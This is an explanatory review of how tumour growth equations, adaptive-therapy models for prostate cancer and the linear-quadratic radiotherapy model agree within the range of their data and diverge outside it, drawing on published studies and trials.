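Cancer treatment often begins before anyone has watched the tumour grow for long, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a dose was right. Researchers therefore use growth equations to predict how large a tumour will become and how much drug would stop it. Several of these equations fit early measurements about equally well but recommend different doses.

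### What the growth laws assume

Each law gives the rate of change of the tumour's volume, V. The parameters a, b and c have different meanings in different laws.

| Law | dV/dt | Assumption | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | aV | A constant share of the cells keeps dividing | None |
| Logistic | aV(1 − V/b) | Growth per unit of volume falls in a straight line as the tumour fills its available space | b |
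| Gompertz | aV ln(b/(V + c)) | Growth per unit of volume falls steeply at first and more gently later | b − c |
| Bertalanffy | aV^(2/3) − bV | Growth is proportional to the tumour's surface and cell death to its volume | (a/b)³ |
| Surface | aV/(V + b)^(1/3) | All cells divide at first, but later only a layer near the surface does | None |

The powers of 1/3 and 2/3 appear because the surface area of a sphere is proportional to its volume to the power of 2/3. In all these laws except the exponential, growth per unit of volume slows as the tumour gets larger. Real tumours also slow down, in animals and in people, but the form of the slowdown differs from law to law. Some of the laws come from other fields. Benjamin Gompertz devised his curve in 1825 to describe human mortality, and the logistic equation of 1838 described populations. Murphy, Jaafari and Dobrovolny (2016) say in *Differences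 in predictions of ODE models of tumor growth* that modellers often choose a law because it is easy to analyse.

### Seven laws fitted to one growth curve

Murphy and colleagues tested how the choice of growth law affects predictions. They took a published growth curve for human cancer cells injected under the skin of mice, with 14 measurements over 114 days. They added two laws to the five above: a "linear" law, in which growth is exponential at first and then constant per day, and the Mendelsohn law, dV/dt = aV^b. They fitted all seven laws to the first seven measurements, which covered 65 days, and tested them against the other seven.

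A different law did best on each of three measures. The Bertalanffy law fitted the first seven points most closely. The exponential law, which has only one parameter, scored best on an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The surface law forecast the later points best, probably because the tumour grew roughly as a sphere in which only the outer cells divided.

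Every law except the exponential underestimated the later growth. The logistic and Gompertz laws put the tumour's maximum size at about 2,000 mm³, which it later exceeded, while the Bertalanffy law put it at about 16,000 mm³. When Murphy and colleagues refitted the laws to all 14 points, the logistic law had the best fit and the best information criterion score, and its estimated maximum rose to about 7,000 mm³. In the same refit, the death rate in the Bertalanffy law fell to almost zero, which removed its size limit.

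The laws also gave different values for quantities a doctor would want. The young tumour's doubling time, estimated from the first seven points, ranged from about 2 days under the Bertalanffy and Mendelsohn laws to about 26 days under the exponential law, which Murphy and colleagues report as a 12-fold difference. The drug concentration needed to suppress the tumour was about six times higher under the Bertalanffy and Mendelsohn laws than under the others.

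### Where the sixfold difference in dose comes from

To find the suppressing dose, Murphy and colleagues assumed that a constant drug supply kills a fixed fraction of the tumour per day, C, and subtracted CV from each law. The logistic law becomes:

dV/dt = V(a − aV/b − C)

When the tumour is very small, aV/b is close to zero, so the tumour shrinks only if C is greater than a. At a lower dose it settles at a volume of b(1 − C/a). The surface law becomes:

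dV/dt = V(a/(V + b)^(1/3) − C)

For a very small tumour the bracket is a/b^(1/3) − C, so the dose must exceed a/b^(1/3). Under both laws, the threshold is the relative growth rate of a tumour that has almost vanished, so it depends on how the law extrapolates from the tumour sizes in the data down to the last few cells.

Under the Bertalanffy law, no constant dose can eliminate the tumour. With a dose C, the relative growth rate is aV^(−1/3) − b − C, and the first term increases without limit as the volume V shrinks. The tumour therefore settles at a volume of (a/(b + C))³. Murphy and colleagues list a − b as the minimum dose for a cure, but substituting it for C gives a steady volume of 1 mm³. Their doubling time for this law is also that of a 1 mm³ tumour. The same applies to the Mendelsohn law.

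The 1 mm³ figure comes from the choice of unit. A maximum of 16,000 mm³ and a doubling time of 2 days imply that a is about 0.36 and b about 0.014. If the researchers had measured volume in cubic centimetres, a would have been 0.036 for the same curve, and the same formulas would have given a doubling time of about 32 days and a suppressing dose one-sixteenth as high. At 500 mm³, the tumour doubles in about 22 days on this curve, close to the 26 days under the exponential law.

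Most of the 12-fold and sixfold differences thus come from the laws' predictions for tumours too small to measure with calipers. This is still a problem for treatment planning, because a cure requires killing the last small remnant, and the laws give widely different growth rates for it.

### Forecasts in 54 mice

A single growth curve is weak evidence about which growth law to trust. In *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014) fitted nine models to data from 20 mice with lung tumours and 34 with breast tumours. They then tested whether the seven models that described the data adequately could predict later measurements. A forecast counted as a success if it differed from the measured value by no more than three standard deviations of the measurement error.

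The generalised logistic law has an extra parameter that changes the shape of the logistic curve. It had the smallest fitting errors for both kinds of tumour but the lowest forecasting success, about 34% for each. It was flexible enough to fit a chance slowdown in the early measurements, which it then extrapolated to a permanent plateau. For the breast tumours, a law with exponential growth followed by linear growth succeeded in 84% of forecasts, and the next best law in 63%. For the lung tumours, no law exceeded 45%.

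Using information from other animals greatly improved the forecasts. Benzekry and colleagues used half the mice to learn typical parameter values, then penalised fits to the other half that strayed far from those values. With three measurements per lung tumour, this raised the share of cases in which the power law (also called the Mendelsohn law) correctly forecast the rest of the curve from 14.9% to 62.7%. Most of the three-parameter laws gained less or even lost accuracy, because their parameters varied so much between mice that the typical values carried little information. The method also relies on the new animal resembling the old ones, and these mice were of the same strain and carried the same cancer cells.

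Benzekry and colleagues' parameters also show how the dose needed to stop a tumour growing depends on its size. Growth stops when the drug's kill rate equals the tumour's relative growth rate, so each growth law gives a required kill rate for any volume. The table uses their median parameters for the lung tumours, which measured between 14 and 1,492 mm³.

| Law | Kill rate to stop growth at 1 mm³ (per day) | At 500 mm³ | At 5,000 mm³ |
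|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with starting size fitted | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.31 | Tumour cannot grow this large |
| Gompertz | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Power law | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

At 500 mm³, well inside the data, the highest rate is only about 25% above the lowest, and the logistic law, which fitted these tumours badly, is the outlier. At the two sizes outside the data, the highest rate is more than three times the lowest.

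### When different equations give the same answer

Koziol, Falls and Schnitzer (2020), in *Different ODE models of tumor growth can deliver similar results*, seem from their title to contradict all this. Their result concerns a different part of the model. Cells that a drug has fatally damaged stay in the tumour for some time and still count towards its volume. The Simeoni model, a standard model of drug effects on tumours in animals, represents this by passing dying cells through a chain of compartments:

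dZ1/dt = growth − k1cZ1

dZ2/dt = k1cZ1 − k2Z2

dZ3/dt = k2Z2 − k2Z3

Here Z1 is the volume of living cells, Z2 and Z3 are the volumes of dying cells, c is the drug concentration, and k1 and k2 are rate constants. Koziol and colleagues replaced the chain with a single compartment and an explicit time delay. They compared the two versions in 19 mice given one dose of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin. The fits were nearly equal, and which version ranked higher depended on the information criterion used.

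In a comparison of four tumour growth laws using data from 21 untreated mice, the Simeoni law, in which growth shifts from exponential to linear, received over 99% of the statistical weight. The other three were the generalised logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy laws.

In a small tumour the Simeoni growth term is close to λZ1, where λ is the early growth rate, so living cells decline when k1c is greater than λ. The dose needed to suppress the tumour therefore depends on the growth term but not on the number of compartments. A planner can use either version to find that dose, but needs the right delay to predict the tumour's size on next week's scan. Koziol and colleagues compared fits but made no forecasts, and every treated mouse received the same single dose, so their data give little information about repeated dosing.

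### Tumours that shrink and then return

In *Classical mathematical models for prediction of response to chemotherapy and immunotherapy*, Ghaffari Laleh, Loeffler and colleagues (2022) tested six growth laws on data from 1,472 patients with lung or bladder cancer, each with at least three tumour measurements. For the 652 patients with six or more measurements, they left out the last three and forecast them from the rest. The Gompertz law and a Bertalanffy law with an adjustable exponent did best, while the classic Bertalanffy law, with its exponent fixed at 2/3, did worst.

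None of the six growth laws could reproduce a tumour that shrinks under treatment and then grows back, because in each law the growth rate depends only on the current volume. A tumour that shrinks past 20 cm³ in March and grows past 20 cm³ in September would need both a negative and a positive growth rate at the same volume, so the laws are misspecified for these patients. Relapse after an initial response is common in cancer, and a model of it needs at least a second quantity, such as the number of drug-resistant cells.

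### A model of competing cancer cells

Doctors treat metastatic prostate cancer by depriving it of testosterone. If the cancer grows despite this, they can add abiraterone, which stops the tumour from making its own testosterone. They track the disease by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. In standard treatment, patients take abiraterone every day until the cancer progresses. This kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with few competitors.

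Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many sensitive cells remain, so that they compete with the resistant cells for space and nutrients. To design a trial of it, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, built a model with three types of cell. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, later reduced it to sensitive cells, S, and resistant cells, R:

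dS/dt = q·rS·S(1 − (S + αSR·R)/(10,000 − 9,000D))

dR/dt = q·rR·R(1 − (R + αRS·S)/10,000)

D is 1 during treatment, when the drug cuts the space available to sensitive cells by 90%, and 0 during a pause. The growth rates are rS and rR, and q is a scaling factor. αRS measures how strongly a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells, compared with how strongly resistant cells hold back one another. αSR measures the effect of resistant cells on sensitive ones.

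The resistant population shrinks when R + αRS·S exceeds 10,000. When there are few resistant cells, this requires more than 5,000 sensitive cells if αRS is 2, but only about 1,670 if it is 6. If αRS is 0.8, it would require 12,500, more than the tumour can hold, so the resistant cells keep growing. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adaptive therapy failed when αRS was 0.8, delayed failure when it was 2 and controlled the tumour indefinitely when it was 6.

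Nobody had measured these coefficients before the trial. For the 2017 model, Zhang and colleagues ranked them using the literature and the judgement of prostate oncologists, which left 22 possible orderings. With twelve of these, the simulated tumour could cycle on and off treatment for a long time. With four, it progressed later under adaptive therapy than under continuous dosing, and with the other six it did not respond to abiraterone.

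### Competition, the cost of resistance and cell turnover

Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, use a model that makes it easier to separate the assumptions behind adaptive therapy. With n for the total tumour volume and K for the largest volume the surroundings can support, sensitive cells s and resistant cells r follow:

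ds/dt = λS·s(1 − n/K)(1 − γD·T) − γT·s

dr/dt = λR·r(1 − n/K) − γT·r

T is 1 during treatment and 0 otherwise, and γD is the strength of the drug. Sensitive cells divide at rate λS and resistant cells at rate λR. γT is the rate at which cells die regardless of treatment, called turnover. Resistance slows division if λR is lower than λS.

Competition enters through the factor 1 − n/K. Without it, resistant cells would grow at the rate λR − γT on any schedule, and pausing would only add sensitive cells to the tumour. With it, a larger tumour slows the resistant cells. Suppose that the tumour fills 20% of its available space under continuous treatment and 60% under adaptive therapy. The resistant cells then grow at these rates:

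| Division rate λR (per day) | Turnover γT (per day) | Growth with space 20% full | Growth with space 60% full | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 0.01 (costly resistance) | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 (costly resistance) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 |

Without turnover, a cost of resistance slows the resistant cells equally under both schedules, so it does not increase the relative advantage of pausing. With turnover, crowding can slow division almost to the death rate, and the same cost then nearly doubles the advantage. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where a cost alone delayed progression under both schedules but did little to strengthen competition.

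*In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* found that the cost of resistance mattered more than cell turnover. However, the study kept each cell type's doubling time the same at low and high turnover, so raising turnover also raised the division rate. This removes part of the effect seen in the table.

It is uncertain whether resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when no drug is present. Some experiments have found a disadvantage in breast cancer, while others have found resistant cells that grow as fast as sensitive ones or faster. *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment*, a review, adds that later mutations can reduce an initial disadvantage, and that adaptive therapy needs the disadvantage in some models but not in others. In the 2017 prostate model, resistant cells had the highest growth rate of the three cell types, based on laboratory cell lines, so any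 disadvantage had to come from the competition coefficients.

The benefit of adaptive therapy also depends on the tumour's size. In *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated sensitive and resistant cells that compete equally. Depending on the starting tumour, adaptive therapy always delayed progression longer than continuous dosing, did so only with a well-chosen pause threshold, or never did. It typically did worse than continuous dosing when the tumour started small, as the crowding factor would suggest. If pausing raises the share of space filled from 5% to 15%, resistant cells divide only about a tenth more slowly.

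These comparisons all use time to progression, which ignores the risks of living with a larger tumour. Browning and colleagues fitted their model to 85 men from an earlier trial of intermittent hormone treatment and simulated adaptive therapy for them. Among men predicted to progress, adaptive therapy reliably delayed progression. They then assumed that any cell on the tumour's surface can spread, so the rate of new metastases is proportional to (n/K)^(2/3). In the example above, a tumour filling 60% of its space would spread about twice as fast as one filling 20%. Adaptive therapy could do worse than continuous treatment on this measure, so the ranking of the two schedules can depend on which harm the modeller counts.

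PSA also tracks tumour size imperfectly. In one of their simulations, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months while the tumour did not change. Such drifts will sometimes trigger a rule that pauses treatment when PSA falls by half.

### The pilot trial

In the trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, each man took abiraterone until his PSA had fallen by more than half, then stopped, and restarted when his PSA returned to its original level. Only men whose PSA had already fallen by at least half on the drug could join. Doctors measured PSA every four to six weeks and took scans every 12 weeks.

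In 2017 Zhang and colleagues reported on the first 11 men, who had received an average of 47% of the standard dose. One had progressed on scans, and the median time to progression would be at least 27 months. The 2022 report covers 17 men and compares them with 16 who met the entry criteria but received continuous treatment at the same hospital.

| | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
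| Median time to progression on scans | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). Four men on adaptive therapy had not progressed after 53 to 70 months. On average, the adaptive group was off the drug 46% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the two-population model to the PSA records. In this fit, resistant cells grew more slowly than sensitive cells (0.0091 against 0.0156 per day), whereas in the cell lines they had grown faster. The ratio αRS/αSR was about 6, compared with about 2 in the pre-trial model. The model predicts progression after 2 to 20 cycles at a ratio of 2, but at 6 it predicts that the resistant cells almost disappear after three or four well-timed cycles.

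Yet the cancer progressed in most of the men on adaptive therapy. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to overtreatment. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, so some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had fallen far enough to pause treatment. In simulations that paused the drug promptly, the same patients did better.

That explanation is plausible but rests on the fitted model. The fit used one competition ratio for everyone, with αSR fixed at 1, and nobody counted resistant cells in the patients. If the ratio is close to 2 in some men, those men would have progressed even with perfect timing.

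### Doubts about the comparison group

Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the 2017 report for comparing groups that may have differed from the start. The report gave no data on predictors of survival on abiraterone, such as haemoglobin and the enzymes lactate dehydrogenase and alkaline phosphatase. It also compared the 11 men with 546 from a large trial of continuous abiraterone, although the 546 had joined before anyone knew whether they would respond. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a randomised trial showed otherwise.

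In *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), the trial team accepted that both comparison groups were "imperfect controls" and published patient data. The adaptive group and the 16 men from the same hospital had similar tumour grades, sites of metastasis and starting PSA, and haemoglobin was above 10 in both. Doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the 16 men, so it remains unclear whether the groups were similar on that measure. The team had planned a randomised trial, but doctors had begun to give abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* concerns adaptive treatment at that earlier stage.

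The 16 men had a shorter published median time to progression than the unselected men in the large trial (14.3 months against about 16.5), even though they had all responded to abiraterone and would be expected to do better. This could be chance in so small a group, but it could also mean that they were sicker in ways the tables do not show.

The trial also counted progression only while a man was taking abiraterone. If a scan showed growth during a pause, he restarted the drug and could return to cycling once he responded. Men on continuous treatment had no pauses during which growth went uncounted, so the rule lengthens the adaptive group's time to progression. The rule cannot explain that group's longer survival, but differences between the groups could.

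### What randomised trials have shown so far

Pausing hormone treatment has not helped in every trial. The SWOG 9346 trial randomly assigned 1,535 men at an earlier stage of metastatic prostate cancer to continuous or intermittent treatment. Median survival was 5.8 years with continuous treatment and 5.1 years with intermittent, according to *The Optimal Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer with Oligometastatic Disease*. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results did not rule out that intermittent treatment was worse.

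Zhang and colleagues argue that this trial did not test adaptive therapy. Every man first had eight months of continuous treatment and could pause only if his PSA fell below 4 ng/mL. In their model, this initial treatment eliminates nearly all the sensitive cells, so the later pauses achieve nothing. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* likewise attributes the weak results of intermittent treatment to schedules that did not adjust to each patient. Zhang and colleagues' model reproduces the trial's result, but they already knew the result when they built it.

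ANZadapt, a randomised phase II trial, directly tests adaptive against continuous treatment with abiraterone or a related drug, enzalutamide. Patients are allocated equally to adaptive treatment or to continuous treatment until progression, according to GenesisCare's *Prostate cancer* page. ANZUP's *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone* page lists the trial as in follow-up. Browning and colleagues expect the first results from a fully randomised trial of adaptive therapy in 2027.

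Until then, the evidence for adaptive therapy in patients comes mainly from the 17 men in Florida. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, a 2025 paper on wider adoption, still compares 27 months with the large trial's 16.5, a comparison Mistry had called incorrect four years earlier.

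## The linear-quadratic model at high radiation doses

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells by damaging their DNA. Radiotherapists traditionally divide the dose into many small sessions, such as 37 sessions of 2 gray (Gy) for prostate cancer. A gray is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. Better imaging and aiming now spare more of the surrounding tissue, so many patients instead receive one to five sessions of roughly 10 to 25 Gy each.

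Radiotherapists use the linear-quadratic (LQ) model to work out which large doses can replace many small ones. It has only two parameters, and clinical results support it at 1 to 5 Gy per session. As with the tumour growth laws, competing models give similar answers within the range of the data but different ones outside it.

### How the model converts one schedule into another

The model gives the share of cells, S, that can still multiply after a session of d gray:

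S = exp(−αd − βd²)

Brown, Carlson and Brenner (2014), in *The Tumor Radiobiology of SRS and SBRT*, trace the model's two terms to the way radiation breaks chromosomes. A cell often dies because two broken chromosomes rejoin wrongly. A single track of radiation can cause both breaks, and the number of such events rises in proportion to the dose (αd). Two separate tracks can also cause one break each, and the number of these events rises with the square of the dose (βd²).

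The ratio α/β is the dose at which the linear and quadratic terms are equal. If α/β is 10 Gy, a typical value for tumours, the quadratic term accounts for a sixth of the effect at 2 Gy and two thirds at 20 Gy.

When the two breaks come from separate tracks, the cell may repair the first before the second occurs. Dividing the dose into sessions therefore spares cells, especially those with a low α/β. If repair is complete between sessions, every session leaves the same share of cells alive, and after n sessions:

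−ln S = n(αd + βd²)

Dividing by α gives the biologically effective dose:

BED = nd(1 + d/(α/β))

Two schedules with the same BED should kill the same share of cells. A European trial in head and neck cancer tested this kind of calculation by comparing 80.5 Gy, given in sessions of 1.15 Gy twice a day, with a conventional seven-week course of 70 Gy, given at 2 Gy a day. For slow-reacting normal tissue, with an α/β of about 3 Gy, the BED is 111 Gy with the smaller sessions and 117 Gy with the conventional course. For a tumour with an α/β of 10 Gy, the BEDs are 90 Gy and 84 Gy. The smaller sessions should therefore have controlled more tumours without increasing late side effects, and Brown and colleagues report that they did.

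Cells also repair damage during a session. McKenna and Ahmad (2011), in *Isoeffect calculations with the linear quadratic and its extensions*, give the standard correction, which multiplies βd² by a factor G:

G = 2(e^(−λT) + λT − 1)/(λT)²

Here λ is the repair rate and T is the length of the session. G is close to 1 for a short session and falls as the session gets longer. At a fixed dose rate, a larger dose takes longer to deliver, so the quadratic term eventually grows linearly with dose. This matters little when delivery is quick. *Radiobiological Meta-Analysis of the Response of Prostate Cancer to High-Dose-Rate Brachytherapy* (Kölmel, Pombar and Pardo-Montero, 2025) cites repair half-lives of 1.5 to 2 hours for prostate cancer. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, G is still 0.96 for a 15-minute session.

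Even with G, the LQ model simplifies the biology. Fuller models follow each piece of damage until the cell repairs it correctly, repairs it wrongly or dies. According to Brown and colleagues, the LQ model's predictions begin to differ from those of the fuller models above about 5 Gy.

### A curve that straightens

On a logarithmic scale, the LQ survival curve bends downwards ever more steeply, while many curves measured in the laboratory become straight at high doses. The linear-quadratic-linear (LQL) model adds a third parameter, δ, to allow for this:

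−ln S = αd + (2β/δ²)(δd + e^(−δd) − 1)

At small doses the second term is close to βd², as in the LQ model. At large doses each extra gray adds the same amount, α + 2β/δ. The formula has the same form as the correction for repair during a session, with δ replacing the repair rate divided by the dose rate. But δ can also represent other causes of straightening of the survival curve, so it need not approach zero when delivery is fast.

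The choice of model changes how much more potent one schedule appears than another. Finkelstein, Timmerman and colleagues (2011), in *The Confluence of Stereotactic Ablative Radiotherapy and Tumor Immunology*, discuss two lung cancer trials, one with three sessions of 20 Gy and the other with four of 12 Gy. The first schedule is 1.7 times as potent as the second under the LQ model, but only 1.34 times as potent under a model that switches to a straight line above a certain dose.

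If the LQ model overstates cell killing in a tumour, the planner may give too little radiation to cure it, whereas overstating damage to a nearby organ makes the plan overcautious.

### Experiments on cells

Miyakawa, Shibamoto and colleagues tested the model's conversion between schedules on mouse tumour cells in *Applicability of the linear–quadratic model to single and fractionated radiotherapy schedules* (2013). From single-dose experiments they estimated an α/β of 3.18 Gy. They then calculated eight schedules, of 1 to 20 sessions, that should all have the same effect as ten sessions of 2 Gy, and delivered them all. Schedules of seven or more sessions left about 0.2% of the cells alive. With fewer sessions more cells survived, and a single dose of 8.71 Gy left 0.97% alive, about five times as many.

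The fitted curve predicted 1% survival for every schedule, which was correct for the single large dose but not for the small doses. Measured survival at 2 Gy was slightly below the curve, and this gap compounds with each session. If 54% of cells survive each session instead of the predicted 63%, about a fifth of the predicted number remain after ten sessions. An α/β of about 7 Gy would reconcile the results for the single dose and the ten small doses, but the curve would then fit the measurements at 4 and 6 Gy less well.

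McKenna and Ahmad's calculations suggest that the LQ model can err in either direction, depending on the doses used to fit it. They fitted the LQ model and a straightening model to four sets of cell data over a wide range of doses, then used each model to calculate the single dose equivalent to 40 sessions of 2 Gy. For one prostate cancer cell line, the LQ model gave 19.0 Gy and the straightening model 16.7 Gy. But an LQ curve with an α/β of 0.5 Gy, which agrees with the straightening model at small and moderate doses, gave only 13.9 Gy. If the straightening model is right, the LQ dose is too high when the curve is fitted to the whole range and too low when it is extrapolated from small doses. For a hamster cell line, the two models gave identical answers.

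Researchers disagree about the highest dose at which the LQ model is reliable. Miyakawa and colleagues suggest keeping the dose below the α/β ratio. *A novel microdosimetry-based formalism for cell survival modelling applicable to hypofractionated radiotherapy* puts the limit for X-rays at 8 to 10 Gy. Brown and colleagues consider the model reasonable up to about 20 Gy, citing measurements of damage to the spinal cord in rats and to the skin and intestine in mice. *Stereotactic, single-dose irradiation of stage I non-small cell lung cancer* quotes the radiobiologist Jack Fowler, who assumed that the model holds up to 23 Gy.

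### Results that looked better than predicted

Radiosurgery treats a tumour, usually in the brain, with one large, precisely aimed dose. In 2008 Brenner and a group led by John Kirkpatrick took opposite sides on the LQ model in back-to-back papers. According to Finkelstein and colleagues, Kirkpatrick's main example was an LQ calculation that it would take at least 25 to 35 Gy to control a brain tumour with high probability. In practice, doses of 15 to 20 Gy were effective. The model therefore seemed to underestimate cell killing, whereas the straightening curves suggested that it overestimated it.

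Later data narrow that gap. Redmond, Gui and colleagues (2020) pooled 56 studies in *Tumor Control Probability of Radiosurgery and Fractionated Stereotactic Radiosurgery for Brain Metastases*. Among tumours up to 2 cm across, 18 Gy controlled more than 85% for a year and 24 Gy about 95%. For tumours of 3 to 4 cm, 15 Gy controlled only about 69%. Reliable control thus requires a dose near the low end of the LQ estimate. These rates may be too high, because patients whose tumours would have regrown may have been more likely to die before that happened.

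Kirkpatrick's side proposed that large doses also kill tumours by destroying their blood vessels. In experiments by Zvi Fuks, Richard Kolesnick and colleagues, tumours were harder to destroy in mice whose vessel cells resisted radiation-induced death. Finkelstein and colleagues call the evidence that the tissue around the cancer cells plays a role "unequivocal". Brown and colleagues point out that giving ordinary mice bone marrow from the resistant strain also made their tumours resistant. Later work suggested that marrow supplies few of the cells in tumour vessels, so other cells from the marrow may explain the result. According to Brown and colleagues, no other laboratory had independently confirmed the vessel theory.

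They also cite an experiment on six kinds of tumour grown in mice. The single doses needed to control half the tumours, more than 20 Gy, matched predictions based on the cells' sensitivity at low doses. If damage to blood vessels had killed many more cells, the tumours should have needed less radiation than predicted.

Brown and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the success of large sessions, which is that they deliver a higher dose. In early lung tumours, the relationship between BED and tumour control appears to be the same for large and small sessions, and precise aiming allows BEDs of 100 Gy or more, which older techniques could not safely reach. They conclude that clinical data give no reason to change the LQ formula.

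That conclusion depends on oxygen. Many tumours contain cells that are short of oxygen, and these need about three times the usual dose. Between sessions, oxygen reaches some of the surviving cells, which makes them easier to kill in the next session. The LQ model as normally used assumes that this reoxygenation is complete, but a single session leaves no time for it. In one simulation that Brown and colleagues cite, a single dose left about 1 in 100 tumour cells alive, compared with 1 in 100,000 after 30 sessions with the same BED. They also mention an unpublished analysis of lung and brain tumours in which single doses did worse than several sessions at equal BED. The formula may be right for well-oxygenated cells but still overstate the effect of one large dose on a tumour.

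### The comparison in lung cancer

*Applicability of the linear-quadratic formalism for modeling local tumor control probability* (2013) compared the LQ model with a version that becomes linear above a threshold dose. The data came from 395 patients with early lung cancer, treated at 13 German and Austrian centres with a median dose of 12.5 Gy per session. The best-fitting threshold was 11 Gy when the analysis used the dose at the edge of the target and 22 Gy when it used the dose at the centre. The threshold did not significantly improve the fit in either case (p = 0.07 and p = 0.86).

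The paper concludes that the LQ model is accurate for lung treatments given in several sessions. The data are compatible with that but do not rule out a straightening curve, particularly in the analysis with p = 0.07. Among patients treated in a single session, dose had no clear relation to tumour control, so their data were little help in choosing a model.

A good fit also does not establish that the model's structure is right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Accelerated Partial Breast Irradiation (APBI)*, a review, reports that the LQ model seems to overestimate killing at high single doses, but also that high-dose treatment controls more tumours than direct killing would explain. Suppose that the survival curve straightens at high doses, leaving ten times as many surviving cells as the LQ model predicts, and that damage to blood vessels then kills nine tenths of them.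 The LQ model would give the correct final number without representing either effect. In a tumour whose vessels withstood the radiation, it would underestimate the survivors by a factor of ten. Nobody has shown that this cancellation happens in lung cancer, but agreement with the total number of tumours controlled could not rule it out.

### One session or two for prostate cancer

Prostate cancer seemed especially suited to large doses per session. Most studies put its α/β at 1 to 4 Gy, and many radiotherapists believe this is lower than the α/β of the bladder and rectum. If so, larger doses per session should increase the harm to the tumour relative to those organs.

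High-dose-rate brachytherapy takes this approach furthest. Doctors pass a strong radioactive source through needles in the prostate, usually under anaesthetic, so a single session spares the patient a second procedure. With an α/β of 1.5 Gy, one session of 19 Gy has a BED of 19 × (1 + 19/1.5), or 260. Two sessions of 13.5 Gy have a BED of 27 × (1 + 13.5/1.5), or 270, which is about 4% higher and would suggest nearly equal results.

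*Prostate high dose rate brachytherapy as monotherapy* (Hudson, Loblaw and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of these schedules in 170 men with low- or intermediate-risk cancer who took no hormone treatment. Those in the two-session group had their sessions a week apart.

| | One session of 19 Gy | Two sessions of 13.5 Gy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer back in the prostate by 5 years | 29.4% | 2.8% |
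| Cancer back in the prostate by 8 years | 35.9% | 11.2% |
| Cancer elsewhere in the body by 8 years | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Median PSA at 8 years (ng/mL) | 0.89 | 0.08 |

The difference in recurrence within the prostate was significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in spread was not. Hudson and colleagues advise against single-session treatment. The five-year figures come from a review by Cozzi, Lazrek and colleagues (2025), *Single-Dose Radiation Therapy for Localized Prostate Cancer*.

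Slightly larger single doses have also had disappointing results. In a trial of 20 Gy that enrolled 35 men, an estimated 62% were free of PSA relapse at six years. In a trial of 21 Gy, the cancer returned in the prostate in 19% of 26 men after a median follow-up of about five years. With an α/β of 1.5 Gy, the BEDs of these doses are 287 and 315 Gy, both higher than that of the two-session schedule. The trials were small and had no comparison group, but their results are consistent with those of the randomised trial.

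The conversion can also fail when every schedule has more than one session. *The Impact of Different Timing Schedules on Prostate HDR-Mono-Brachytherapy* describes 210 men at a Swedish centre. PSA relapse occurred in 4.7% of those given three sessions of 11 Gy and 14.6% of those given two of 14 Gy. The BEDs, again with an α/β of 1.5 Gy, are 275 and 289 Gy, so the schedule with the higher BED had the higher relapse rate. The men were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

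In Cozzi and colleagues' review, the share of men with intermediate- or high-risk cancer who had no PSA relapse at ten years was 64% after one session, 72% after two and 76% after three. The differences were not statistically significant.

### A wrong parameter or a wrong curve

A higher α/β would explain the trial's result without changing the model. Kölmel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of brachytherapy that estimated α/β at about 23 Gy. At that value, the BED is 35 Gy for the single session and 43 Gy, or 23% higher, for the two sessions.

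In 2025 Kölmel and colleagues pooled 20 brachytherapy studies with 3,239 men and doses of 6 to 21 Gy per session. They first let α/β take any value from 1 to 100 Gy. The LQ model then did slightly better than the LQL model on an information criterion, mainly because it has one parameter fewer. Its best-fitting α/β was 100 Gy, the highest value allowed, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded anything below 17 Gy. Brown and colleagues favour raising α/β in this way over adopting a new curve, because an LQ model with a higher α/β can closely match a model whose curve straightens at high doses.

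However, that value conflicts with results from external-beam radiotherapy. *Radiobiological Meta-Analysis of the Response of Prostate Cancer to Different Fractionations* (Pardo-Montero, González-Crespo and colleagues, 2023) covered 16,536 men who had received up to 10 Gy per session. The LQ model worked well for low- and high-risk cancer, with an α/β of 2.0 and 2.8 Gy. The LQL model fitted intermediate-risk cancer better, but much of its advantage came from one group of 157 men with unusually poor results.

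The LQ model thus worked fairly well for external beams at up to 10 Gy per session, but it can fit the brachytherapy results only with a very different α/β. Shuttleworth and colleagues' test for misspecification would detect this conflict because it compares estimates from different experiments. The brachytherapy data alone could not reveal it, because the LQ model looked like the better choice for those data.

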